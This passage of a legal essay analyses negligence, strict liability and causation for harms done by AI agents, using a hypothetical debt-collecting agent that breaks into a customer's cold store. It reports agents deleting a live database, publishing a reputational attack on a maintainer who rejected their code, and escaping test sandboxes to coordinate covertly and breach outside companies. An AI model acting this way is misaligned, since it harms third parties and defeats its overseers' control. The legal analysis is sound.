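All of these claims require a defect or a careless person. The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper considers what happens when there is neither. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the paper's description of a liability gap, in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm an AI system causes. The Commission connects such gaps with systems that are becoming more autonomous and adaptive. The law firm Wiggin points out that complex supply chains worsen the difficulty, and that many claims also require proof of what the defendant knew.

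Mukherjee and Chang attribute these gaps to agents' "fluid agency", meaning that an agent's behaviour varies by chance, changes as it interacts with its user and adapts to new settings. With older software, at least one person's responsibility was clear. The user of a word processor controls what it produces, and the manufacturer of a narrow diagnostic tool can predict how doctors will use it. The user of an agent has less control because they do not choose its steps, and the maker has less foresight because it does not know the task the agent will be given and may not know the purpose it will be used for. In one of their examples, users gradually turn a system for drafting contracts into one that makes financial forecasts.

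They worry that either nobody may be liable, or the law may blame the nearest person for harm done by a machine that person barely controlled. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the second result a "moral crumple zone". Their example is *People v. Riad*, in which a driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot switched on. Dana might think her position is similar to the driver's.

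They propose to stop trying to trace each harm to its origin. They would consider strict liability for developers of high-risk systems and wider liability for organisations that deploy them, with reductions for those that can show careful testing and monitoring. For common, smaller harms they suggest no-fault funds like the American scheme for vaccine injuries. Users would still be liable in negligence for foreseeable misuse. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) also treats quick relief for victims and assigning blame as separate aims, and recommends combining both with market incentives.

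The claim that contributions cannot be separated is most convincing for a text that a person and a model have revised together many times, and less convincing for a break-in. Dana's logs show that she set the goal and gave the access, and that the agent selected the password. They may not show why the model treated a cold store as a way to collect a debt, but that gap concerns the developer far more than it does Dana. Mukherjee and Chang themselves accept that better methods of proof might make fault-based claims workable. Their paper *Operational Agency* proposes examining a system's goals, predictive abilities and safety features as evidence of human fault.

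Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, reaches a similar problem through the philosophy of tort. Under the theory of corrective justice, a defendant must pay to repair a wrong he did to this particular claimant. The claimant's need and the defendant's wealth are not enough to make him pay. If a machine learns harmful behaviour from its surroundings, there may be no wrong of this kind. Releasing the machine was wrongful only if it created a foreseeable and unreasonable risk. Even if somebody was careless, the claimant may be unable to show that the carelessness caused the harm, since something the machine encountered later may have caused it.

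This is awkward for anyone who would make the developer pay instead of Dana. A developer who tested its agent thoroughly seems no more of a wrongdoer than a user who locked away her passwords. The arguments about testing and spreading costs are good policy reasons for making the developer pay, but a defender of corrective justice might say they justify a tax or an insurance fund as much as a lawsuit. Huberman's later answer, vicarious liability for the deployer, would still make Dana pay.

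### Dangerous activities and the CLAIM Act

Tort law has long imposed strict liability for certain dangers. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had a reservoir built on his land, and water burst through old mine workings into his neighbour's mine. He had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable because he had brought something dangerous onto his land and it had escaped. American courts developed this into a rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under section 20 of the Restatement, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

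In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a trailer full of petrol broke away from a lorry and spilled its load on a road in Washington State. A young driver came upon the spill and died in the fire. The state's supreme court imposed strict liability, partly because such a fire usually destroys the evidence of what went wrong. Victims of AI systems might make a similar complaint, since nobody can read the reasons for an act from the billions of numbers in a neural network. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can preserve the model and run it again.

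An agent that chases invoices would fail the Restatement's test because most of its tasks risk no physical harm and businesses commonly use such products. English law is even narrower, because in *Transco v Stockport* (2003) the House of Lords confined *Rylands* to exceptionally dangerous things that escape from a defendant's land.

Strict liability would not remove every argument about proximate cause either. Huberman points out that it covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a court called advanced AI abnormally dangerous because it can break into computer systems, the rule would probably cover the harm at the cold store. If the court's reason was that the AI might help somebody make a weapon, Dana's customer would recover nothing under the rule, however powerful the model inside Dana's agent.

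Legislators could write a broader rule. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, offers American states a model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Its drafters reason that no victim or deployer could absorb or insure losses on that scale. According to the institute's summary, the bill places no liability on deployers or end users, and victims need not prove a defect. The bill would not cover Dana's case, because the loss of $80,000 worth of stock is not a catastrophe.

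A federal proposal is closer to her problem. On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct). The press release carried by Targeted News Service presents the bill as a way to hold developers accountable for harm their agents cause. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Dana's customer is one of these third parties, and under such a rule he would not have to find a flaw in the developer's testing.

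A statute that makes the developer liable does not automatically release the user. The customer could still accuse Dana of carelessness with her passwords unless Congress ruled that out. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that a rival bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make operators as well as developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking by agents.

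### Britain's self-driving cars

Britain has already relieved one group of users of some liability. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who need not prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, but the victim does not have to wait for that dispute to be settled. An owner who tampers with the software, or fails to install an update he ought to know is critical to safety, can lose some of this protection.

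The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the "user-in-charge", a person who sits where he could take control while an authorised self-driving feature drives the car. He isn't criminally liable for how the car drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the regulator takes the matter up with the authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for how the car behaves. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and he loses his immunity if the car signals him to take over and he fails to do so in the time allowed. The government plans to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

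The immunity depends on several conditions. Before it authorises a car, the government must be satisfied that the car can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver, and the authorised company must have the money and competence to meet its obligations. The driver in *Riad* would not have qualified for the immunity, because Autopilot required him to keep watching the road.

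By analogy, a legislature could relieve an agent's user of liability once an independent body had tested the product for a defined job and found that, unsupervised, it was at least as safe as a careful person. The agent would need to hand back control clearly and in good time when it reached the limits of that job, and keep records showing who was in control. A solvent company or insurer would have to agree to pay for any harm it caused. Dana's agent meets almost none of these conditions. Nobody has certified it for debt collection, its job has no fixed limits, and no law requires her to insure it. An agent that could only read invoices and send approved reminders might meet them before long.

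### What users still decide

Dana made the agent much more dangerous by giving it her email and all her files, whereas a passenger who names a destination hardly changes how dangerous the car is. Users also decide what the agent is for and where it works. The same product might be harmless when it sorts photographs and dangerous when it has a deadline and the controls of a chemical plant. The developer cannot know that a particular wholesaler keeps an old password in a folder, while Dana could have found out in a minute.

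There may also be no developer to sue. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, alter them and run the altered model on a private computer. The original model's publisher may be abroad, insolvent or anonymous. The EU directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the whole product. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised European representative.

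The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, takes a similar approach. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary says that foreign developers would have to name someone in the US to receive legal papers before offering a system there. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* explains that deployers would be liable for modifying or misusing a system, but a court could dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent. This protects users while still giving victims someone to sue. It would not help Dana much if she had downloaded a model, removed its safeguards and built her own agent, but then she would be the maker as well as the user. Another model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), likewise stops treating the original developer as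 the manufacturer once someone else has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

Relieving users of all liability would also remove a reason for them to take care. If the developer paid whatever happened, Dana would save nothing by moving the password folder. She might also switch off the approval prompts, since that would save her time and she would bear none of the risk. The developer could raise her price or cancel her account, but only after the stock had thawed.

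*Liability for Robots*, an economic analysis, proposes a rule called manufacturer residual liability that avoids much of this. Careless operators and victims still bear the losses they cause, and the manufacturer pays for accidents that happen even when both were careful. Manufacturers then have a reason to make safer machines, and because their expected liability raises the price, operators have a reason not to overuse them. The price discourages overuse less when an agent is sold on a flat monthly subscription, since an extra errand costs the user nothing. A developer could correct that by charging more for risky jobs or for access to more accounts.

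Under this rule, Dana owes nothing if she locked away her passwords and had somebody check the agent's plan, and the customer can still recover his $80,000 from the developer. If she left the folder within reach, she would still have to pay.

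## Whether a machine's choice can break the chain of causation

Suppose the customer proves that Dana was careless to leave the password folder within the agent's reach. Dana can still argue that the agent decided to use the password, and that its decision came between her carelessness and the loss. If a court agrees that the login was a superseding cause, she owes nothing for the stock, however careless she was.

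The four positions differ on this argument. On the instrument view, it must fail because a tool does not decide anything. On the negligence view, it succeeds only if a login like this one was not among the dangers that made her conduct careless. Supporters of the employee rule barely need to answer it, since an employer is liable for a clerk's deliberate wrongs as well as his accidents. Anyone who wants the developer held liable must rebut the same argument when the developer makes it.

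### A breeze and a can of petrol

Lawyers have two main tests for a superseding cause. One comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), in which the Oxford scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described how judges and ordinary people trace harm back to its cause. Suppose a man drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, he caused the fire. But if the flames are dying out when a stranger pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. Hart and Honoré attribute this difference to the stranger's act being free, deliberate and informed. Nobody forced or frightened him into it, he meant to spread the fire, and he knew what petrol does. When a human being acts like that, we normally stop tracing the harm further back.

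They also thought that a coincidence could break the chain. If a man knocks somebody down and a falling tree happens to kill the victim as he lies there, the attacker did not cause the death, even though the victim would otherwise have been somewhere else.

American courts more often ask whether the intervention was one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct careless. Under section 449 of the American Law Institute's second Restatement of torts, published in 1965, a third person's act, whether innocent, careless or criminal, does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act was "the hazard or one of the hazards which makes the actor negligent". The reasoning is persuasive, because it would be odd to call somebody careless for failing to guard against burglars and then excuse him because a burglar broke in. Section 34 of the third Restatement extends the idea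 to "a force of nature or an independent act". In effect, it applies the scope-of-risk test to whatever came between the defendant and the harm.

Hart and Honoré's test therefore depends mostly on the intermediary, and the hazard test on what the defendant did wrong.

### The firework, the syringe and the yacht

In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lit firework into a crowded market hall. It landed on a stall, and a man named Willis picked it up and threw it across the hall. It landed on another stall, whose owner, Ryal, threw it again. It hit Scott in the face, exploded and put out one of his eyes. The court held Shepherd liable. The chief justice did not regard Willis and Ryal as free agents, because they had acted "under a compulsive necessity for their own safety". Shepherd would also be liable under the hazard test, because a firework in a crowd is dangerous partly because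 people will throw it away from themselves.

The tests also agree about *Derdiarian*, where a driver had a seizure and crashed into the roadworks. The contractor blamed the driver for not taking his medication. But the driver was not acting freely during the seizure, and he had not meant to hit anybody. New York's highest court used the hazard test, holding that an intervening act cannot be a superseding cause if the risk of that act is "the very same risk which renders the actor negligent". A barrier is meant to stop cars that leave the road, whatever the reason.

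The tests give different results in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed the syringe to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter. The judges considered when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely injects himself. Their answer, quoted in *Benjamin Luke Field v R*, was "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." Under the hazard test, the chain of causation would have held, because the danger of giving a man a loaded syringe is that he will inject himself.

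Late in 2026 the UK Supreme Court confirmed the rule in the case of Benjamin Field, who had pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher. Farquhar changed his will in Field's favour. Field secretly drugged him, urged him to drink and tried to make him believe he was developing dementia. Farquhar died in 2015 after drinking whisky on top of a sedative. At Field's murder trial, the judge told the jury that giving Farquhar the whisky could be a cause of death if Field meant it to kill him and Farquhar did not know that. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case* reports that the Supreme Court considered this a misdirection. A person's decision to drink can be informed even if he does not know that the supplier wants the drink to kill him.

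An earlier appeal court had compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer whose friend falsely promises to rescue him if he gets into difficulty. The swimmer does not know how dangerous the swim is, so his choice is not "informed" and therefore not free in the relevant sense.

Field's case helps with AI agents because it shows that the rule depends on whether a responsible adult decided to do the act. Field had manipulated Farquhar for months and hoped he would drink, so the drinking was neither independent of Field nor a surprise to him. Farquhar's decision could still break the chain of causation.

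English courts have not always applied the rule so strictly. In *Wallace, R v*, a woman threw acid over a man, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain, and doctors in Belgium later ended his life at his request. The trial judge held that his request and the doctors' act broke the chain, but in 2018 the Court of Appeal decided that a jury should consider the question. Some academics thought this decision inconsistent with *Kennedy*. It is easier to defend when compared with Willis and Ryal, since a man in unbearable pain may not be choosing freely either.

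In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), three officers took a party of young offenders to work on an island in Poole Harbour and went to bed, leaving them unsupervised. Seven of them stole a yacht and damaged another. Nobody had forced them, and they knew they were doing wrong, so on Hart and Honoré's test they broke the chain. Yet the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, because the officers' job was to control the offenders and taking a boat is an obvious way to escape from an island. Lord Reid limited this to intervening acts that were very likely, not just possible. Hart and Honoré explained such cases by a separate ground of liability, for giving somebody an opportunity to do harm that one had a duty to prevent.

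*Empress Car v National Rivers Authority* (1998) went further. A company kept diesel in a tank whose tap had no lock, and had fitted a pipe that bypassed the wall meant to contain spills. Somebody, probably a vandal, opened the tap, and the diesel ran into a river. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution because vandalism is an ordinary fact of life. But the offence did not require carelessness, and the judges in *Kennedy* refused to apply this reasoning to manslaughter, remarking that causation is "not a single, unvarying concept".

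### What kind of intermediary an agent is

Dana's agent is least like the man with the syringe in *Kennedy*. He was entitled to make decisions about his own body, and the law treated the consequences as his responsibility. An agent has no such entitlement, and nobody can hold it responsible for the consequences. The man in *Kennedy* also died as a result of his own choice, whereas Dana's customer had not chosen anything.

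The agent resembles Willis and Ryal in that it acted only because of something another person had started, although it was not afraid or in danger. If it had malfunctioned, for instance by sending the same email 10,000 times, it would be more like the driver in *Derdiarian*. It is not much like the vandal in *Empress*, who came from outside, because Dana brought the agent in herself. The young offenders are a better comparison, because they were supervised for the very reason that they would act on their own initiative. Unlike the agent, however, they were people whom a court could punish.

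An animal is an even closer comparison to an AI agent. A dog works out for itself how to get what it wants, it isn't a person, and it has a keeper. The law does not treat the dog's choices as breaking the chain of causation, so a man who knows that his dog bites cannot defend himself by saying that the dog decided to bite.

Under the old common law, a keeper was strictly liable if he knew that his animal had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. Section 23 of the third Restatement preserves this rule and extends it to keepers who had reason to know. Under the old law, if the keeper did not know, someone hurt by a tame animal usually had to prove that the keeper had been careless. In *Cox v Burbidge* (1863), a horse that had strayed onto a road kicked a child. The owner was not liable, because nothing suggested that he knew the horse was apt to kick, and horses do not ordinarily kick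 children for no reason.

English law has since become stricter. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), several badly frightened horses broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. The House of Lords held the keepers liable under the Animals Act 1971 by three votes to two, although they had not been careless, because horses that are usually placid are known to behave like this when they panic. An agent that is harmless on most tasks but takes drastic steps when obstructed has a similar tendency.

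If courts applied the old rule to agents, Dana would not be strictly liable for the first break-in, but she would be for a second one after reading about the first in the log. The comparison is imperfect because a vicious dog's temper is its own, whereas Dana's agent runs on the same model as thousands of others, so one user's incident is evidence about all of them. A dog, unlike an agent, can also harm only what is physically near it. And the Animals Act covers only animals, so an English court could not use it to impose strict liability for agents. The comparison is more useful for causation, since it shows that judges can deal with an intermediary that makes choices without treating it as a responsible person.

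### Whether only a person can break the chain

Hart and Honoré's rule about free and informed acts applies only to human beings. A supporter of the instrument view might therefore conclude that nothing an AI agent does can break the chain of causation. Yao's *Acting with AI* comes close to this view. It describes California's AB 316 as part of a shift away from the "fiction" that an AI system's autonomous action breaks the chain of accountability.

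This goes too far, because things that are not persons sometimes relieve a defendant of liability. In *Nichols v Marsland* (1876), the heaviest rain in living memory burst the banks of ornamental lakes, and the water swept away four bridges. The landowner was not liable even under the strict rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, because the judges regarded the storm as an act of God. A falling tree that kills the victim of an attack can likewise relieve the attacker of liability for the death.

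Only a person, however, can break the chain of causation by choosing. A storm or an animal relieves the defendant of liability only when what it did was too far outside the risks he was responsible for. If the law treats an AI agent like a storm or an animal, Dana has to show that the login was too far outside the risks that made her conduct careless. Showing that the agent chose to log in would not help her.

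Someone might object that it is prejudice to treat a choice differently because software made it. The logs may record that the agent identified the account as the customer's, compared several ways of putting pressure on him and picked the refrigeration. If a debt collector had done the same, we would call it deliberate and informed.

Part of the answer may be that we stop tracing harm at a person because that person can be held to account for it, and nobody can be if we stop at a program. But the stranger with the petrol breaks the chain even if the police never find him, because he did wrong and it still makes sense to blame him. An agent owes nobody a duty, so it has done no wrong we could blame it for. If legislators gave software legal duties and the means to pay damages, Dana's argument would become much stronger.

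### Unpredictability

Dana could drop the point about choice and argue only that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Kowert reported that some people have expected courts to accept this argument from developers of learning systems.

Unpredictability alone does not make the login a coincidence in Hart and Honoré's sense. In their example, the tree would have fallen whether or not the attacker had hit anybody, and the victim happened to be lying under it. The agent, by contrast, entered the customer's account because Dana had told it to get his invoice paid.

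Unpredictability also does not always help the defendant. Shepherd did not know that Willis would pick up the firework, or that it would end up in Scott's face, but not knowing where a firework will go is a reason not to throw it into a crowd. Similarly, Dana's ignorance helps her only if she did not know that the agent might do any damage with her passwords, and it is not enough that she could not tell what it would do next.

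*Fardon v Harcourt-Rivington* (1932) involved the most surprising kind of harm. A couple left their dog in a parked car. It jumped about and broke a window, and a splinter of glass flew into a passer-by's eye. The House of Lords held that people must guard against reasonable probabilities but not "fantastic possibilities". The couple won because they had not been careless, so the court did not need to decide whether the dog had broken the chain of causation. Users should win most cases where an AI agent does something freakish for the same reason.

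The remaining cases are those in which the user was careless, but what the agent did had nothing to do with what made her careless. Suppose Dana's folder also contained the telephone number of the customer's caretaker. The agent ignores the passwords, rings him, pretends to be a refrigeration engineer and persuades him to switch off the cold store. Leaving the folder within reach is still a factual cause of the loss. But it was careless because of the passwords, and a sensible wholesaler would not worry about a telephone number. On the hazard test, the call relieves her of liability for that carelessness. On Hart and Honoré's test, it probably doesn't, because the agent is not a human being and the caretaker did not know what he was really doing.

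### The plea that describes the hazard

Under the hazard test, Dana also looks more careless the more independent her lawyer makes the agent sound. To show that the login was the agent's own doing, he must describe a program that finds its own routes to a goal, uses whatever it can reach and doesn't ask first. The customer's lawyer can then use the same description to argue to the jury that Dana shouldn't have left such a program alone with a folder of passwords.

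Yao retells a newspaper report from March 2026 that illustrates the difficulty. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. If somebody had suffered a loss by relying on the agent's promise and sued him for carelessness, he could have argued that the agent made the deal entirely by itself. But that would also be a good reason to think he was careless to leave it running while he slept.

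This reply to the autonomy defence is persuasive, but it does not work against every user. The test is what a reasonable person would have known before the harm, and a defendant may have learned of the agent's independence only because of the harm. When Dana tells the court that her agent uses any password it finds, she may be repeating what an expert discovered in the logs six months later. She hasn't admitted that she knew or should have known this when she typed the instruction.

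The product may also have hidden the hazard from her. Suppose the seller advertised a program that drafts reminders and waits for approval, and an overnight update let it act without asking. Dana would have had no reason to treat it as anything more than a typing aid. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang discuss a related problem, in which a product creates subordinate agents without telling the user. They write that the user's ignorance is then "structurally guaranteed by the developer's design choices", and that the user's failure to step in cannot be a superseding cause that protects the developer, because the developer's design made that failure likely.

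A user might also know about one kind of independence and not another. Everybody who uses an agent for email knows that it chooses its own words, but they may not know that it will operate somebody else's refrigeration. If the customer could count any kind of independence as the hazard, every user would concede the case by switching the agent on.

Finally, describing a hazard does not prove that running the risk was careless. The rider in *Hammack v White* knew, as everybody does, that a horse can bolt, but he was still entitled to try out his new horse in a London street. If Dana had locked away the passwords and limited the agent to one mailbox, she could admit that it had a will of its own, so to speak, and say that was why she took those precautions.

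The reply succeeds against Dana on these facts because she gave the agent an obvious means of doing harm and knew it would choose its own steps. It proves very little against a user who was careful or whom the seller misled.

### The developer's risk

Mukherjee and Chang make the same kind of argument against developers. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several subordinate agents that copy a great deal of copyrighted material. They argue that if the developer built an agent with a high risk of doing this, the copying does not break the chain of liability, because it is "the very materialization of the risk" that the developer created.

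They reach this conclusion by drawing a graph of everyone involved, including the software, and grading each link as heavy, moderate or light. The grade depends on the goal somebody gave the agent, how foreseeable the harm was, and whether somebody left out a reasonable safeguard. In their example, the link from the developer is heavy because the developer put speed ahead of legal compliance, its own tests had shown the agent resorting to infringement as the quickest method, and its only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites. The link from an ordinary user is light, but it becomes heavy if the user orders the agent to get past a competitor's access restrictions. Such an order may be a superseding cause that relieves the developer of at least some liability.

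The conclusion is right on those facts, but it rests mostly on the facts rather than the graph. A developer that knew its agent was inclined to break the law and did little about it would lose under section 34 even without a graph. Mukherjee and Chang do not claim that an agent's act can never break the chain. They would find no fault if neither a reasonable developer's inquiries nor the system's own predictions had revealed the risk. But they would treat the developer as knowing about any warnings in the agent's logs. This seems fair, though it might tempt a developer to keep fewer logs, unless courts treated that as careless too.

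One of their real examples is more convincing because it does not depend on assumptions about what the developer knew. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the accident as a side collision and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to correct the fault. Although nobody at Cruise chose to move the car at that moment, it would be strange to call the manoeuvre a superseding cause, because misclassifying a crash is one of the main dangers of a driverless car.

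The same reasoning can apply to a user. If the login resulted from a risk that the developer created in training, it may also have resulted from one that Dana created by leaving old passwords where the agent could read them. Two people's carelessness can cause the same loss, so proving that the developer's risk led to it does not rule out Dana's.

### Dana's case and a better test case

On Hart and Honoré's test, the login does not break the chain of causation between Dana's instruction and the harm. It may have been deliberate and informed in some sense, but it was not a human act, and it was not a coincidence, since it followed from her instruction. The rule protected Kennedy, who handed somebody a loaded syringe, because the decision to use it was another person's. It does not protect Dana, who left a password near a program, because no other person decided to use it, even though Kennedy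 had a much better idea of what would happen next. The customer still has to prove the rest of his claim before Dana must pay.

The hazard test gives the same results as the scope-of-risk test. The chain of causation holds if Dana was careless with the passwords, but the login is probably a superseding cause if her only lapse was the curt instruction.

The false message needs a separate analysis because people acted on it. Suppose one of the customer's clients read that the customer was insolvent and cancelled an order. Nobody forced the client to cancel, but he did so because the message deceived him. Since his decision was not informed, it does not break the chain of causation under Hart and Honoré's test. It does not break the chain under the hazard test either if Dana was careless about what the agent might write, because the danger of a false report is that people will believe it.

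No appeal court in either country seems to have decided whether an agent's choice can by itself relieve its user of liability. Dana's case might not settle this, because a judge could hold that the login was an obvious hazard of loose passwords and say nothing more about agents. A better test case would involve a user with a smaller lapse. Suppose she left the agent running over a weekend without checking on it, and it broke into the customer's system through a software flaw, without a password. A jury finds that she was careless to leave it unsupervised, and she appeals on the ground that the break-in was the agent's own decision.

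The clearest ruling would be that an agent's act is never a superseding cause merely because the agent chose it, and can be one only if it fell outside the risks that made the user's conduct careless. That would end the autonomy defence as a separate argument about causation in negligence. If the court instead treated the agent's plan like the act of a free and informed adult, users would have a defence that grew stronger as their software became more capable. The hazard test and the animal cases both favour the first ruling, and Hart and Honoré's test does not support the second. In England the Supreme Court could settle the point, but in America each state's highest court would have to decide it. Juries and trial judges would still have to decide what a reasonable user should have expected an agent to do.

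## What users can foresee about agents' unprompted acts

Whether a reasonable user should have foreseen an agent's act depends partly on what was known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men were paralysed after minor operations at an English hospital in 1947. The hospital kept its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which the judges thought had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Lord Justice Denning wrote that a court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and the men lost because doctors did not learn of the danger until a textbook described it in 1951.

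Knowledge about agents goes out of date quickly. If Dana had sent her agent to chase the invoice in January 2026, the press would not yet have reported that one agent had attacked a stranger's reputation, another had wiped a company's live database, and a large group of agents had broken into another firm's computers. By December she could have read about all three. Her customer has to show what she should have known on the day she typed the instruction, and cannot rely on anything reported later.

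What a user should foresee also depends on who the user is. Section 290 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts requires everyone to know the characteristics of things that are "matters of common knowledge at the time and in the community". That is roughly the standard for a consumer who asks an agent to rebook a holiday. Businesses must do more to stay informed. In *Stokes v GKN* (1968), where a factory worker had died of a cancer caused by oil, the judge said that an employer must keep reasonably abreast of developing knowledge about such dangers, and must do more than average if it knows more than average. Courts expect the most of manufacturers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an American appeals court held asbestos companies to the knowledge of an expert in their field. An AI developer that runs its own agents would struggle to argue for a lower standard, since its staff write much of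 the research that experts in its field read.

### PocketOS and its customers

An AI agent's deletion of PocketOS's production data in April 2026 is the most useful business example, because both the user and the company that hosted the data published accounts of it. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote the first, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine job in a test environment. Nobody had deliberately given it access to the live database. It deleted the data using an access token, in effect a password for software, that Crane had created only for managing web addresses.

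Most of the harm fell on PocketOS's customers, who are mainly car-rental firms. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the hosting company, Railway, later restored the data within half an hour of its chief executive and Crane getting in contact.

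Crane could have foreseen that an agent might delete something important. His own post lists earlier examples. In December 2025 an agent kept running commands after its user typed an order to run nothing, and another user lost a dissertation after asking for help finding duplicate articles. Crane compiled the list to show that Cursor had a poor record, but a lawyer for one of the rental firms could use it to show what a software company should already have known.

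It is less clear that Crane could have foreseen what this token would do. He writes that he had no idea it could delete anything, that Railway gave no warning, and that Railway's tokens could not be limited to one purpose. Abdelwahab disputes the last point in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that customers could already create narrower tokens. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. On those facts, a court might excuse a shopkeeper who followed the same steps but expect a firm of programmers to have checked what the token could do.

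Crane had also relied on Cursor's documentation, which described guardrails that could stop commands from damaging live systems, and PocketOS had added written rules of its own. "I thought we were protected," he told Leib. Relying on a seller's description is usually reasonable, but less so once other customers have publicly complained that the guardrails failed.

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and the agent listed the rules it had broken. The list, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence because a model will write an explanation whenever asked, and the explanation need not match what caused the act. A court would do better to rely on the logs, the token and the instructions.

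### The post about Scott Shambaugh

A private individual can also run an agent that harms a stranger. In February 2026 an agent submitted a minor change that might have slightly sped up matplotlib, a free charting library for Python. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, recounts that Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the submission, and that the agent responded with a link to a blog entry it had written accusing him of prejudice. In his own posts of the same title, Shambaugh described the entry as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

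The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The agent was meant to find and fix bugs in free scientific software. It had its own account on a code-sharing site and a blog it could publish to without approval. The operator released its standing instructions, which included having strong opinions and not backing down when it was right.

Shambaugh called the incident the first of its kind. If it was, the operator could argue that nobody had an earlier example to learn from. That argument would be fair for someone who had given the agent neutral instructions, though it would be much stronger in February than in March. But this operator did not need to know anything about AI to foresee an unpleasant post. Anyone who tells an assistant never to back down, gives it a blog and stops reading what it writes can expect one sooner or later.

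Like this post, the message Dana's agent sent to her customer's clients attacked the reputation of someone who had obstructed the agent's task. Dana had not told her agent to be combative, but she had given it a deadline, and by the spring of 2026 she could no longer have claimed that no agent had ever done such a thing.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, OpenAI told the models to hack but did not tell them to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents were not supposed to have internet access or communicate with one another, yet some 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Agents then reached the internet and entered Hugging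 Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a computing company, and into a user's account at another service.

The attack surprised outsiders. KQED quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who found it "mind-blowing" that it had happened autonomously. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, who called the attack "almost entirely self-directed" and was particularly surprised that the agents had picked Hugging Face as a target.

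OpenAI had more reason than they did to expect trouble. CyberScoop reports that the company's own investigation found that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool warned staff about suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios reports that the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Its report also describes agents coordinating the hack on an unauthorised message board.

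The test was safe only if the agents stayed isolated, and the alert about a message board showed that they had not. The alert does not prove that anybody at OpenAI foresaw an attack on a stranger, but an expert who learned of it could foresee that the agents might act outside the test, even without knowing whom they would affect. As with Dana, it would matter how generally a court described the harm, but OpenAI would have trouble under any description except a very narrow one.

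*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, broke out of their test environments that summer, reached the internet and breached other organisations. Anthropic, too, was both the maker and the user of its agents. Because two leading developers lost control of agents during testing within a short period, neither they nor their competitors can plausibly treat the next escape as a freak event.

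### California's suit

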